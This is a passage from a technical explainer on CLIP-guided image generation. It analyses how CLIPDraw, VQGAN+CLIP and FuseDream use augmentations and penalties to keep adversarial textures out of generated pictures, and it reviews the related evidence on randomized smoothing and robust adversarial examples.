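| **Pixels** | Not tested | Textures without composed shapes |
| **256 strokes** | High scores, unrecognizable | Recognizable drawings |

Neither strokes alone (bottom row) nor augmentation alone (right-hand column) was enough. The empty cell matters less, because Freiberger and colleagues later got unrecognizable, high-scoring images from bare pixels, and *Direct Ascent Synthesis* eventually returned to pixels, splitting the picture across many resolutions.

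The pixel result is less certain than the stroke result. Both versions used the same settings, and 250 steps may be too few to optimize 150,528 pixel values, even if they are enough for a few thousand stroke parameters. The *malazan* programmer, who also worked without a generator, got recognizable soldiers and mandalas from random windows but had trouble with the composition. Augmentation may therefore be enough to produce recognizable pieces but not to organize them.

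The evidence in 2021 consisted of example images, which Frans and colleagues judged themselves. They picked examples to make a point elsewhere in the paper, but not in this comparison. They collected no ratings from people who hadn't seen the prompts, and they left the details of the distortions to future research.

### Scores on new distortions and from other CLIP models

When Frans, Soros and Witkowski published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, they added measurements. They ran seven prompts from 10 random starts each, made 64 newly distorted copies of every finished image, and averaged the CLIP scores of the copies. Over the seven prompts, CLIPDraw averaged 0.43 and CLIPDraw without augmentation 0.25. The unaugmented images had scored high during optimization but lost that advantage once distorted, which supports the view that adversarial textures depend on exactly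 how their pixels line up with CLIP's input. (The scores for pixels repeat one value, 0.385 ± 0.009, for five of the seven prompts. This looks like a copying error, so they can't settle how pixels compare.)

The test does favor CLIPDraw, because it uses the same CLIP model for scoring and the new distortions are similar to those CLIPDraw optimized against. BigGAN, whose images look the most like photographs, averaged only 0.33. CLIPDraw's 0.43 is suspiciously high, since photographs and paintings that fit their captions score around 0.3. The drawings are recognizable, but something besides likeness must be raising their scores. Repetition may be one cause, since Frans and colleagues note that CLIPDraw often draws the subject several times in different styles.

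CLIPDraw also reports that other augmentations made no noticeable difference, and concludes that simple augmentation is enough to get recognizable images out of CLIP. This holds for strokes, but the paper's own pixel images are evidence against it as a general claim.

*VectorFusion* (2022), which describes a rival program that draws with the help of Stable Diffusion, includes a somewhat more independent evaluation of CLIPDraw. The evaluation used 128 captions and two larger CLIP models, OpenAI's L/14 and OpenCLIP H/14, which other researchers trained on different data. The table gives the percentage of drawings for which each model ranked the right caption first among the 128.

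| Strokes | CLIP L/14 | OpenCLIP H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58.6% | 47.7% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 77.3% |
| 128 | 73.4% | 67.2% |

Guessing would give less than 1%. With 64 strokes, CLIPDraw scored higher than single images from Stable Diffusion, which got 67.2% and 69.5%. Other CLIP models therefore also match something in its drawings to the prompt, whereas the images of Gupta and colleagues worked only on the model they had attacked. *VectorFusion* describes the drawings as messy and calls the scores "artificially high" because CLIPDraw optimizes the same kind of score. Both scoring models are CLIP models and probably share biases with the one CLIPDraw optimizes, including a tendency to give higher scores to images that contain written words.

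The drop from 64 to 128 strokes could mean that the extra freedom allows patterns that other models don't recognize. It could also mean that the drawings with more strokes needed more steps. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### A canvas that has to carry a load

A restriction can also come from outside the picture. Barber, Henry and Haile (2026), in *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints*, reuse CLIPDraw's distortions in a program called TIDES, which designs towers, bridges and beams that resemble a prompt. It adjusts a grid of cells, each holding an amount of material between 0 and 1, and minimizes

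c + β₁m − β₂v

where c measures how much the structure gives under a load, m is the difference between the amount of material and a target, v is the CLIP score, and β₁ and β₂ are weights.

A grid of 128 by 128 cells has 16,384 adjustable numbers, about five times as many as 256 strokes have. But TIDES blurs the grid and pushes each cell toward solid or empty, which makes fine grain and intermediate grays hard to produce. When Barber and colleagues optimized the CLIP score alone, they still saw the features described in the prompt, along with floating pieces of material. So a grid of pixels with CLIPDraw's augmentations can produce recognizable shapes if something else limits fine detail.

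To get rid of the floating pieces, TIDES blanks every cell that bears almost no load before CLIP scores the design, so detached decoration adds nothing to the score. When Barber and colleagues removed this step, the floating material came back.

They tested the designs' mechanical behavior in a laboratory by bending 3D-printed beams. Under the same force, beams designed for "honeycomb, many hexagons" and "large arch" bent about 13% and 19% more, respectively, than a beam designed for stiffness alone. They had no comparable independent test of how well the designs matched the prompts visually, only example images and the CLIP score that the program had optimized.

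### Written words and double readings

Even with augmentation, CLIPDraw wrote words from its prompts into the drawings. In "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appear in the top right corner, and in "Third Eye" the two words are scattered around the picture. A drawing for "Hashtag" contains the word many times.

Letters stay readable after a change of perspective, and a crop that cuts off one copy of a word may contain another. Strokes also suit writing well, since a few curves can form a letter. The 2022 paper suggests that BigGAN and VQGAN, another image generator, cannot write text because they learned from natural images. That claim is too strong, since Colton and colleagues had found the word "galaxy" in a picture from Big Sleep.

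Writing in an image raises its CLIP score because internet captions often repeat words that appear in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. They found writing in 54.6% of the images, and in about 61% of those, the caption shared at least one word with the writing. They then painted over the shared words and rescored the images with CLIP ViT-B/32. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.299, while painting over randomly chosen areas of similar shape left it at 0.334. The shared words therefore added about 0.035 to the score, roughly a quarter of the gap between noise and a good match.

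LAION-2B is not the data OpenAI used to train CLIP, and it may contain more writing because its makers used CLIP scores to decide which pairs to keep. Lin and colleagues also found that larger writing did not usually score higher, which would explain why drawing a word in a corner can raise the score. They suggest that CLIP treats writing as a loose collection of words, in which case "third" and "eye" don't need to be next to each other.

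CLIP can match a picture of written text to the right string even when the string isn't a real word. In tests by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), reported in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, it picked the right string from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time for random letter strings and 76% of the time for real words. An optimizer can therefore raise an image's CLIP score by spelling out almost any prompt in it. When they generated images with CLIP and VQGAN, nonsense prompts were more likely than real words to produce lettering, presumably because there was nothing else to draw.

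Double readings of a prompt survive distortion for the same reason. For "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race, who are still recognizable as joggers after a change of perspective. For "A painting of a starry night sky", it drew a sky in a painterly style, along with a painter and a canvas with swirls like Van Gogh's. The words CLIP rated closest to the "Fast Food" drawing included both "jogging" and "hamburger". CLIPDraw compares the drawing with a single vector for the whole phrase, so the score does not require the drawing to show only one meaning. Adding joggers may also raise the score of crops that contain no hamburger, as a second lighthouse did in the earlier example.

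### Negative prompts and removing the ability to spell

Frans and colleagues tried to correct such results with negative prompts, which are descriptions the drawing should not match. With one negative prompt n, the program maximizes

s(x, t) − 0.3 s(x, n)

averaged over the distorted copies. Penalizing "Words and text" gave a "Hashtag" drawing with fewer words and more faces of the kind seen on social media. Penalizing "Purple" and "Red" turned a torii gate green, and penalizing "many sailboats" left one sailboat where there had been several.

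Most negative prompts, however, changed little, according to Frans's blog post. Frans and colleagues found none that reliably improved quality, even among general ones such as "a low-quality drawing".

The weight of 0.3 may be part of the reason. If writing the prompt's words adds 0.035 to the score, as in the LAION images, the lettering must also raise the match with "Words and text" by 0.035 / 0.3 ≈ 0.12 for the penalty to cancel the gain. That is most of the difference between the scores of noise and a good match. A larger weight would penalize lettering more, but it would also push the optimizer harder toward patterns that lower the "Words and text" score without removing any letters. Both scores come from CLIP, so the penalty has the same weaknesses as the score it is meant to correct.

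Materzyńska and colleagues dealt with lettering more directly, by changing the vectors the program compares. They trained a matrix W that projects CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors to 256 dimensions. The training keeps a photograph close to the same photograph with a word printed on it, and moves pictures of words away from the matching text. The program then maximizes the cosine similarity between Wf(x) and Wg(t), where f(x) and g(t) are the original image and text vectors.

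With this score, text-recognition software found far fewer of the prompts' words in images made with VQGAN. Some letters remained, along with textures that looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. The projection also discarded some useful information, and CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. But its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading written labels.

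## VQGAN+CLIP: a codebook decoder, a penalty and a stack of augmentations

VQGAN+CLIP, which Katherine Crowson released in April 2021, kept Big Sleep's method but replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, a network that builds a picture from a grid of vectors chosen from a fixed list. VQGAN could draw a wider range of things than BigGAN, and for the same reason it did less to keep adversarial textures out. To compensate, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues added more kinds of augmentation and a penalty on large latent values, as they describe in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022).

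Programmers freely copied and altered the notebook, so settings differ between versions. In *clipit*, dribnet traces one version back through a program by nerdyrodent to the notebooks of Crowson and Murdock, who had independently combined the same two networks.

### Encoder, codebook and decoder

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, designed VQGAN to compress pictures into short sequences that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could learn to continue. VQGAN has three parts:

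- *The encoder* turns a picture into a grid of vectors. In the version most notebooks used, each vector has 256 numbers and stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture 256 pixels wide and high becomes a 16 by 16 grid.
- *The codebook* is a list of 16,384 vectors of the same length, called codes, which the network learns in training. VQGAN replaces each vector z in the grid with the nearest code, the one that minimizes ‖z − zₖ‖ over all codes zₖ.
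- *The decoder* turns the grid of codes back into a picture.

Esser and colleagues trained all three parts together to reproduce photographs. They compared each copy with its original on features that matter to human vision, rather than pixel by pixel. They also trained a discriminator, as in a GAN, to tell real patches from reconstructed ones, which pushed the decoder to produce crisp fur, stone and foliage.

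Only 973 of the 16,384 codes are used. Even so, a 16 by 16 grid can hold about 10⁷⁶⁵ different combinations of them, and hardly any of those show a recognizable scene. Esser and colleagues selected combinations with the transformer, which learned from photographs which codes tend to occur together. VQGAN+CLIP discards the transformer and selects codes by optimizing the CLIP score.

### Searching the grid

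The parameterization is a grid of vectors, one per cell, which the optimizer can move freely. Each pass runs as follows.

1. **Snap.** The program replaces every vector with the nearest code.
2. **Decode.** VQGAN's decoder turns the codes into a picture.
3. **Score.** CLIP compares many altered views of the picture with the prompt.
4. **Pass the gradient straight through.** A tiny movement of a vector usually leaves the same code nearest, so the true gradient of the snapping step is zero. The program instead calculates how the score would change if the code itself moved, and applies that gradient to the free vector as if there had been no snapping.
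5. **Clamp.** After the update, the program moves any number that lies outside the range of the codebook's values back to the nearest limit.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each code is a single number, that the only codes are 0 and 1, and that the free value starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.15 on every pass. The first pass brings it to 0.45, which still snaps to 0, so the picture stays the same. The second brings it to 0.60, which snaps to 1, and the picture changes abruptly. The clamp keeps the free value from drifting far beyond the codes. Without it, a value that had drifted up to 4 would need 24 downward steps of the same size before it snapped to 0 again, and the gradient would have no visible effect until then. A value clamped at 1 needs four.

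Because of snapping, slight changes to the latent code don't affect the image, so the optimizer can't use them to add a faint pattern that raises the score. It can still select a bad combination of codes.

### Plausible patches without a plausible whole

VQGAN's latent code is also much larger than BigGAN's 1,128 inputs. For a 512 by 512 picture, the code is a 32 by 32 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. That makes 262,144 numbers, a third of the number of pixel values.

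BigGAN's training also constrained the layout of an image more than VQGAN's did. BigGAN's discriminator evaluated whole images, so its generator had to learn to draw dogs with one head. VQGAN's discriminator evaluated patches, and its decoder only had to reproduce the arrangement the encoder gave it. A decoder that can reproduce any photograph must be able to render a very wide range of arrangements, including a row of beaks. One layer of the decoder combines information from the whole grid, but training never required it to correct an implausible layout.

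An experiment by Esser and colleagues shows how much they relied on the transformer to keep different parts of an image consistent. They limited it to a window of 16 by 16 codes and varied how many pixels each code covered. When each code covered 8 by 8 pixels, the window spanned only half the width of a face, and the samples included a face with half a beard. When the window spanned the whole face, the facial features were consistent.

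In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such a grid with CLIP as the only guide. They compared it with TiTok, a later codebook model that stores a whole picture in 32 codes with no spatial arrangement, so one code may affect the lighting or background blur throughout the picture. They evaluated the results with SigLIP, a separately trained image-text matching model that was not used for guidance.

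They first checked that optimizing an image against CLIP would not easily fool SigLIP too. Starting from photographs unrelated to the prompts, they optimized the pixels directly against CLIP. The average CLIP score rose from 0.12 to 0.59, but the average SigLIP score rose only from −16.2 to −14.4. Searching over TiTok's 32 codes from the same photographs gave a lower CLIP score of 0.36 but a far higher SigLIP score of −0.3.

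They then compared different latent codes, starting from photographs closer to the prompts. FID, the statistical distance from real photographs, is better when lower.

| Latent code | CLIP score | SigLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiTok, 32 codes | 0.39 | 2.53 | 15.1 |
| TiTok, without snapping | 0.43 | 3.05 | 17.1 |
| VQGAN grid | 0.44 | 2.42 | 34.3 |

The VQGAN grid reached the highest CLIP score, but its SigLIP score was slightly lower than that of the 32 codes and its FID was more than twice as high. The extra CLIP score therefore didn't come from a better match to the prompt. Lao Beyer and colleagues describe the pictures from two-dimensional grids as spatially incoherent, as one would expect from a model that only enforces plausible patches. The test didn't include Crowson's full set of augmentations or her penalty, so it measures the prior more than the finished method.

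The evidence on snapping is less clear. Lao Beyer and colleagues suggest that it keeps the optimizer from behaving adversarially. Without it, the pictures were less realistic but had higher CLIP and SigLIP scores for matching the prompt. Snapping seems to have kept the pictures closer to photographs but made them follow the prompt less closely.

### The loss and the augmentations

Crowson and colleagues minimize a squared spherical distance instead of maximizing the cosine directly. With the image vector û and the text vector v scaled to length 1, and φ the angle between them, the notebook code computes

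d = 2 arcsin²(‖û − v‖ / 2) = φ² / 2

For a single view, this ranks pictures exactly as the cosine does. A cosine of 0.15, about what noise scores, gives a distance of 1.01, and a cosine of 0.30 gives 0.80. The two measures differ only in how they weight each view in the update, with the distance giving a weight proportional to φ / sin φ. A view that scores 0.15 gets about 8% more weight than one that scores 0.30, so the choice of distance probably matters little.

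For the experiments in the paper they ran 400 passes of Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each number, at a learning rate of 0.15. On each pass the program took many random crops, as Big Sleep did, and then altered them further:

- *Horizontal flips* mirror some of the views. They also mirror any lettering, so a word painted into the picture reads correctly in only some of them.
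- *Affine changes* rotate, shift, stretch or slant a view, keeping parallel lines parallel.
- *Perspective changes* tilt it, as in CLIPDraw.
- *Color jitter* varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- *Gaussian noise* adds a random amount to every pixel value.

The geometric changes move a pattern relative to CLIP's input grid, which disrupts fine textures for the reasons given earlier. Noise would leave the gain from an adversarial pattern intact in the linear approximation from the first section. It can help only because CLIP is not linear and a pattern may stop working when its surroundings change. The noise is also much larger than the one-level attacks described earlier, with an average standard deviation of about 13 brightness levels out of 255 in one widely copied version of the code.

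That version also dropped the random crops. It makes 32 copies of the whole picture, shrunk to CLIP's input size, and gives each copy its own affine change, perspective change and color jitter, each with a probability of 70%. It sometimes blanks out a rectangle too. About 9% of the copies, or three in 32, get neither geometric change, so a texture that depends on exact alignment works in only a few views per pass. Big Sleep had failed without crops, but this version made pictures without them, so other ways of varying the views can apparently replace crops. Using whole-picture views should also reduce the pressure to repeat the subject, since most of them already contain it.

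Crowson and colleagues say the augmentations reduce noise in the gradient. They write that the gradient from a single image is "quite noisy", but that most of an image's meaning survives a crop or a change of color, so averaging over many altered copies makes each update less variable. Without random alterations, though, the gradient for a given picture is the same every time, so "noisy" must mean that it changes erratically between nearly identical pictures. Averaging would smooth out these changes, but it would also stop rewarding patterns that work in only one view. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, but *FuseDream* examined them more closely.

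Crowson and colleagues recognize that a crop may cut out the main object, but say this causes no trouble in practice. Their own comparison of augmentations suggests otherwise, because one benefit they report is fewer unwanted duplicates, which crops tend to encourage.

### The penalty on latent values

Without constraints, VQGAN produced unstructured pictures. Augmentation made them more coherent, but Crowson and colleagues found that they often still contained "patches of unwanted textures". They therefore added a penalty on the size of the latent values:

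Loss = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) · (Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_N²)

Here L_CLIP is the average distance over the views, Z₁ to Z_N are the numbers in the grid, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is L2, so it pulls each number toward zero in proportion to its size.

A cell's code can stay away from zero despite the penalty if CLIP's gradient keeps pushing it in the same direction. If the pushes are weak or change direction from one pass to the next, they mostly cancel, and the penalty gradually brings the code close to zero. Crowson and colleagues call this parsimony, and describe it as driving low-information codes to zero.

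"VQGAN-CLIP" doesn't explain where the unwanted textures came from, but there are two likely sources. The search starts from random pixel values, so areas that barely affect the score may keep some of that initial texture, which the penalty should remove easily. Other textures may be adversarial, and the penalty removes those only if they increase it by more than they improve the score. The penalty depends only on the size of the latent values, so it suppresses a useful detail as strongly as a useless one that needs equally large values.

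The program weakens the penalty as it runs, so the penalty acts mainly while the overall layout is forming and interferes less with the details added later. In the widely copied version, the penalty is off unless the user sets a weight. When it is on, it is 67 times weaker on the hundredth pass than on the first.

Many users removed the remaining artifacts by hand. They stopped the program early, edited the picture, and restarted the search from the edited version.

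### Comparisons by eye, and two measurements

The evidence for the individual augmentations is a grid of nine pictures. For each of three augmentations, Crowson and colleagues took one prompt and show a picture made with no augmentation, one made with only that augmentation, and one made with all of them. They report that:

- the affine change reduced clutter and duplicates, in "a child's drawing of a cathedral";
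- the perspective change made three-dimensional space more consistent, in a picture of a "universal library";
- noise separated the foreground from the background better, in a city at night.

The first result fits the idea that shifting and rotating the views makes small repeated fragments less effective at raising the CLIP score. The other two are harder to explain, and changing only the random start might have produced differences just as large. They judged the pictures themselves, by eye. They didn't test flips or color jitter separately, or remove one augmentation at a time from the full set to see whether the others could replace it.

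They also compared three ways of searching the codebook, again by eye, on four prompts. An earlier version of the program, called codebook sampling, kept a probability for every code in every cell. That requires about 4.2 million numbers for a 16 by 16 grid, compared with 65,536 for the free vectors. It was too slow for interactive use and tended to settle on particular codes before a penalty could take effect. Codebook sampling and free vectors without the penalty both gave muddled pictures, while free vectors with the penalty gave finer detail. All three methods can reach the same pictures, since the decoder receives a grid of codes in each case. The improvement must therefore come from the search procedure and the penalty, not from a stricter prior.

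Lao Beyer and colleagues report results for two similar measures, although they used TiTok's 32 codes and started from photographs. Averaging the score over eight crops, each covering 75% of the picture, raised the CLIP score only from 0.39 to 0.40 but the SigLIP score from 1.81 to 2.55. This is better evidence than any of the pictures because most of the gain was in the SigLIP score, which the search hadn't optimized.

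An L2 penalty raised the Inception Score from 165 to 182 but lowered the SigLIP score from 2.46 to 2.07. The Inception Score rewards pictures that a classifier can identify confidently and that cover many classes. Its rise agrees with Crowson's observation that the penalty gives better-structured pictures, but the lower SigLIP score suggests that they may follow the prompt less closely.

Their pictures were coherent even without augmentation, which VQGAN's grid did not achieve. A stricter prior apparently leaves less for the augmentations to do.

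### The human ratings

Crowson and colleagues also asked people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They used 12 prompts and four systems. They chose the best of five pictures per prompt for each competing system, but made only one attempt per prompt with VQGAN+CLIP.

| System | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP | 4.6 |
| GLIDE (filtered), guided by CLIP | 3.3 |
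| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE (filtered), classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |

VQGAN+CLIP had the highest average rating on 11 of the 12 prompts. On the other, CLIP-guided GLIDE beat it 5.0 to 4.7. The paper doesn't say how many people gave ratings, but every average in its table is consistent with six raters.

The pictures were not optimized against human ratings, and people wouldn't have given 4.6 to pictures that looked like noise. The ratings therefore show that any remaining textures did not usually hide the subject. They are much weaker evidence of how many textures there were. Raters were told to score a good-looking picture that missed the prompt below a worse-looking one that matched it, so a picture could be full of stray texture and still get a 5. The raters also knew the prompts, which makes a vague shape easier to recognize.

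The choice of prompts also helped hide stray texture. Most asked for art, such as an oil painting of sweets or an astronaut in the style of van Gogh, and a viewer can take such texture in a painting for brushwork. Crowson and colleagues say that photorealism was not their main goal. They also made six pictures "by" famous artists and submitted them to Google's reverse image search, which each time returned a real painting by that artist as the closest match. The optimization did not use the search engine, so the likeness is not just a quirk of CLIP. But a painter's style consists largely of color and texture, which VQGAN's patches handle well, and the pictures often lacked cohesion.

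None of the rated pictures came from VQGAN+CLIP without its augmentations or its penalty. The ratings therefore can't show that either countermeasure worked.

The rivals were weaker versions of DALL·E and GLIDE. minDALL-E is an independent imitation of DALL·E with 1.3 billion parameters, versus the original's 12 billion. The GLIDE models were the ones OpenAI had released. According to *GLIDE* (2021), the main experiments used a model with 3.5 billion parameters, while the released one had 300 million and was trained on images without people. OpenAI had refused Crowson and colleagues access to the full models.

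Crowson's raters also ranked the two GLIDE entries in an unusual order, with CLIP guidance above classifier-free guidance. Classifier-free guidance steers the picture by comparing the model's predictions with and without the caption, and doesn't use CLIP. OpenAI's raters preferred it to CLIP guidance for both realism and match to the caption when they judged the full model on captions of photographs. Perhaps the small model had learned too little about art to follow art prompts without CLIP, but the two tests differed in too many ways to tell.

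*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduces Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, and a set of 200 prompts that test counting, spatial relations, unusual combinations of objects and the like. Raters compared eight pictures from Imagen with eight from a rival, and strongly preferred Imagen to VQGAN+CLIP for both image quality and match to the prompt. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the original work, now concedes on its *VQGAN-CLIP* page that the results "tend to be worse" than those of models trained to turn text into images, though the method costs far less because it needs no training.

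## FuseDream: why averaging over altered copies resists adversarial images

FuseDream searches BigGAN for a picture that matches a prompt, as Big Sleep did, but it maximizes CLIP's average score over randomly altered copies of the picture. Notebook authors had been scoring altered copies for most of a year when FuseDream was published in December 2021, but they still explained the benefit in different ways. In the FuseDream paper, Liu and colleagues defined the averaged score formally and argued that it works because a pattern that fools CLIP on one copy usually fails on the others.

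### Higher scores for the same picture

Two demonstrations show how the plain CLIP score misleads a search. In the first, Liu and colleagues attacked an ordinary photograph with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on classifiers. The photograph looked almost the same afterwards, but its CLIP score was much higher.

The second demonstration used BigGAN. Liu and colleagues started from a latent code that produces a dog and maximized the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, in slightly different colors. The search found an adversarial image even though BigGAN can't set pixels individually.

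Liu and colleagues see connected faults in the score and the optimizer. Small changes to any image can easily raise the score, so an optimizer that climbs from its starting point makes those changes without ever producing a cat. They demonstrate this with only one photograph and one dog, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

### AugCLIP

Their remedy is a score they call AugCLIP. For an image x and a text t, it is

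s_Aug(x, t) = E[s(A(x), t)]

where s is the CLIP score, A is a random alteration, and E means the average over all the alterations that the program might draw. The alterations come from DiffAugment, a set designed for training GANs on small collections of images. It changes the colors, shifts the picture, resizes it, and blanks out a random square. The program cannot compute the full average, so it estimates it from a sample of altered copies.

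When Liu and colleagues started from the same dog and maximized AugCLIP, they quickly got a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose about as much as when they had maximized it directly, but maximizing the plain score had not raised AugCLIP in the same way. As pictures of a cat, the recolored dog and the white cat therefore had about the same plain CLIP score, but the white cat had a higher AugCLIP score.

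AugCLIP also withstood the fast gradient sign attack. This is a fairly weak test, because that attack takes a single step while FuseDream takes 1,000.

Liu and colleagues also tried each alteration separately. Each affected the pictures differently, and they thought the pictures made with all of the alterations looked best. Those pictures also scored highest, but they computed the scores with the full set of alterations, which favors pictures optimized with that set.

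### What averaging does to the gradient

A small calculation shows why it is hard to fool many altered copies of an image with one pattern. Suppose there are 100 copies, and let g₁ to g₁₀₀ be the gradients that describe how each copy's score changes with the pixels of the original. Suppose also that the gradients have the same length G and are at right angles to one another, so that a pattern suited to one copy has no effect on the scores of the rest.

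Against a single copy, the best pattern of size ε points along that copy's gradient and raises its score by εG. The gradient of the average score is

ḡ = (g₁ + … + g₁₀₀) / 100

and its length is √(100 G²) / 100 = G/10. The best pattern of size ε now raises each copy's score by only εG/10, a tenth of the gain against one copy. In the first section's example, an invisible change of one brightness level per value added 0.118 to the score. Against 100 such copies it would add about 0.012.

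Averaging preserves the full effect of a change that shifts every copy's score equally. If shortening the dog's muzzle raises each copy's score by 0.05, the average also rises by 0.05.

Real gradients are unlikely to be exactly at right angles. If the cosine between any two of them is ρ, and there are N copies, the length of the average gradient is

G √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

The table gives the resulting gain per copy, as a percentage of the gain against a single copy.

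| Cosine between gradients | 10 copies | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 51% | 50% |

Once the gradients have something in common, extra copies soon stop helping. At a cosine of 0.1, going from 10 copies to 100 reduces the gain from 44% to 33%, and no number of copies can bring it below 32%. More varied alterations can bring it lower because they reduce the cosine. The right-hand column also applies to a long run, since the program draws new alterations at every step and a lasting pattern has to work on all of them.

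Averaging also changes what each step consists of. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy's gradient has a part of length 1 that all copies share, such as the direction that makes the dog more like a cat, and a part of length 5 that is specific to that copy. In a step based on one copy, the shared part accounts for 1/26 of the squared length, or about 4%. After averaging over 100 copies, the copy-specific part shrinks to 0.5 and the shared part accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, so most of the step goes toward drawing a cat rather than adding a pattern.

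### The rival account: a steadier gradient

The gradient for a fixed image doesn't vary until the program adds random alterations, and averaging over more copies removes only some of the variance they add. This counts against the different explanation Crowson and colleagues had given for their augmentations, that they reduce the variance of each update.

With N copies, the program moves the image along

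(1/N) [∇s(A₁(x), t) + … + ∇s(A_N(x), t)]

Averaged over the random draws, the gradient estimate from N altered copies equals the gradient of AugCLIP, whether N is 1 or 1,000. Altering the image therefore changes what the program maximizes, while using more copies only makes each estimate of the gradient more precise.

The two accounts predict different results when a program scores only one randomly altered copy per step. If the benefit came from a steady gradient, this would work even worse than scoring the unaltered image. If the benefit comes from the new objective, one copy per step should already provide most of it.

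Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) ran a similar test with an image classifier in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They adjusted pictures to look more like a chosen class, scoring copies with random noise added at each step, and varied the number of copies per step from 1 to 75. They saw little difference between 20 copies and more. With a single copy, the pictures were only slightly less developed, and a terrier, for example, had fewer ears. Even with one copy per step, a run of 300 steps uses 300 different samples of noise. Sloan's comparison of crop counts gave a similar result, as even two crops per pass produced a picture.

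Crowson and colleagues may instead have meant that the gradient changes erratically between nearly identical pictures. If so, their account is compatible with Liu and colleagues' account, because evening out those changes also alters what the program maximizes.

### What smoothing theory guarantees

Kaur and colleagues were studying randomized smoothing, a defense for classifiers. It replaces a network's output f(x) with its average output over noisy copies of the input:

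f̂(x) = E[f(x + e)]

where each entry of e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. AugCLIP has the same form, with a wider range of alterations in place of the noise.

Pushing a picture toward a class with an ordinary classifier produced a grainy version of the original. Using a smoothed classifier instead produced recognizable features of the class. The smoothed classifier could also turn a blurry random image into something that resembled the class, but the results often lacked overall coherence. For example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

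The amount of noise affected the composition. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they tried σ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Weak noise tended to scatter features across the picture, while strong noise tended to produce a single instance of the object. A likely reason is that strong noise hides small fragments, so only something large can still raise the average. Strong noise could also reduce the repeated subjects in CLIP-guided pictures.

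These results don't transfer directly to CLIP. Kaur and colleagues compared a classifier trained on noisy photographs with one trained on clean photographs, so some of the improvement may come from the training on noisy photographs, which CLIP did not have, rather than from the averaging.

The theory behind smoothing limits how fast an averaged score can rise. For any function h whose values lie between 0 and 1, and any change δ to the image,

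Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) ≤ ‖δ‖ / σ

Here ĥ is the smoothed function, ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The more noise the program adds, the larger a change must be to produce a given rise in ĥ.

For CLIP, however, the limit is too loose to be useful. It applies to scores between 0 and 1, so we convert the CLIP score s to (1 + s)/2. A rise from 0.15, about the score of noise, to 0.30, a good match, becomes a rise from 0.575 to 0.65. Φ⁻¹ then goes from 0.189 to 0.385, so the change to the image must have a length of at least 0.196σ, or 0.098 at σ = 0.5. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image by one brightness level is a change of length √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52, about fifteen times as long.

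The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an invisible pattern that raises the smoothed score from the level of noise to that of a good match. For that, σ would have to exceed 7.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The inequality has to hold for every function, including ones far easier to fool than a trained network, so averaging does better in practice than the theorem guarantees, though only experiments can show by how much.

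### Adversarial objects that survive a change of view

Experiments have also produced the strongest objection. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made images that stay adversarial when someone rotates, rescales, shifts or brightens them or adds noise. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximizes

E[log P(y | A(x′))] − λ E[d(A(x′), A(x))]

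where P is the probability that a classifier gives to a wrong class y, x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, d measures how different the two look, and λ is a weight. The first term is an average over random alterations, just as in AugCLIP. Athalye and colleagues were using it to attack a network, four years before Liu and colleagues used it as a defense.

They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier assigned an altered photograph to the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of these views. They then designed color patterns for 3D models, which fooled the classifier in 83.4% of simulated views, and printed two of the objects. The classifier labeled 82 of 100 photographs of a plastic turtle, taken from various angles, as a rifle, and 59 of 100 photographs of a baseball as an espresso.

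The same kind of average produced a cat for Liu and colleagues, but for Athalye and colleagues it produced an object that looks like a turtle and is classified as a rifle. Much of the difference comes from the second term of Athalye and colleagues' formula, which penalizes visible change. The optimizer therefore can't draw a rifle and can only use adversarial patterns. FuseDream has no such penalty, so its optimizer can draw a real cat, which raises the score of every copy.

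The result also depends on what the optimizer can change. Athalye and colleagues could set the color of each point on the turtle's surface, while FuseDream can only adjust BigGAN's inputs. When Frans and colleagues optimized pixels directly, with CLIPDraw's distortions and no penalty on visible change, they got textures rather than composed pictures. Evidently, an optimizer that is free to draw the subject can still produce a texture if one that survives the distortions is easier to reach.

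Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial image generally needed a larger change to work across a wider range of transformations. This fits the calculation above, in which averaging makes a pattern less effective for its size but not impossible. An attacker whose changes must stay invisible may be unable to make them large enough. A program generating a picture from scratch has no such limit, so it can use a stronger pattern unless drawing the subject raises the score faster.

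### How strong the alterations have to be

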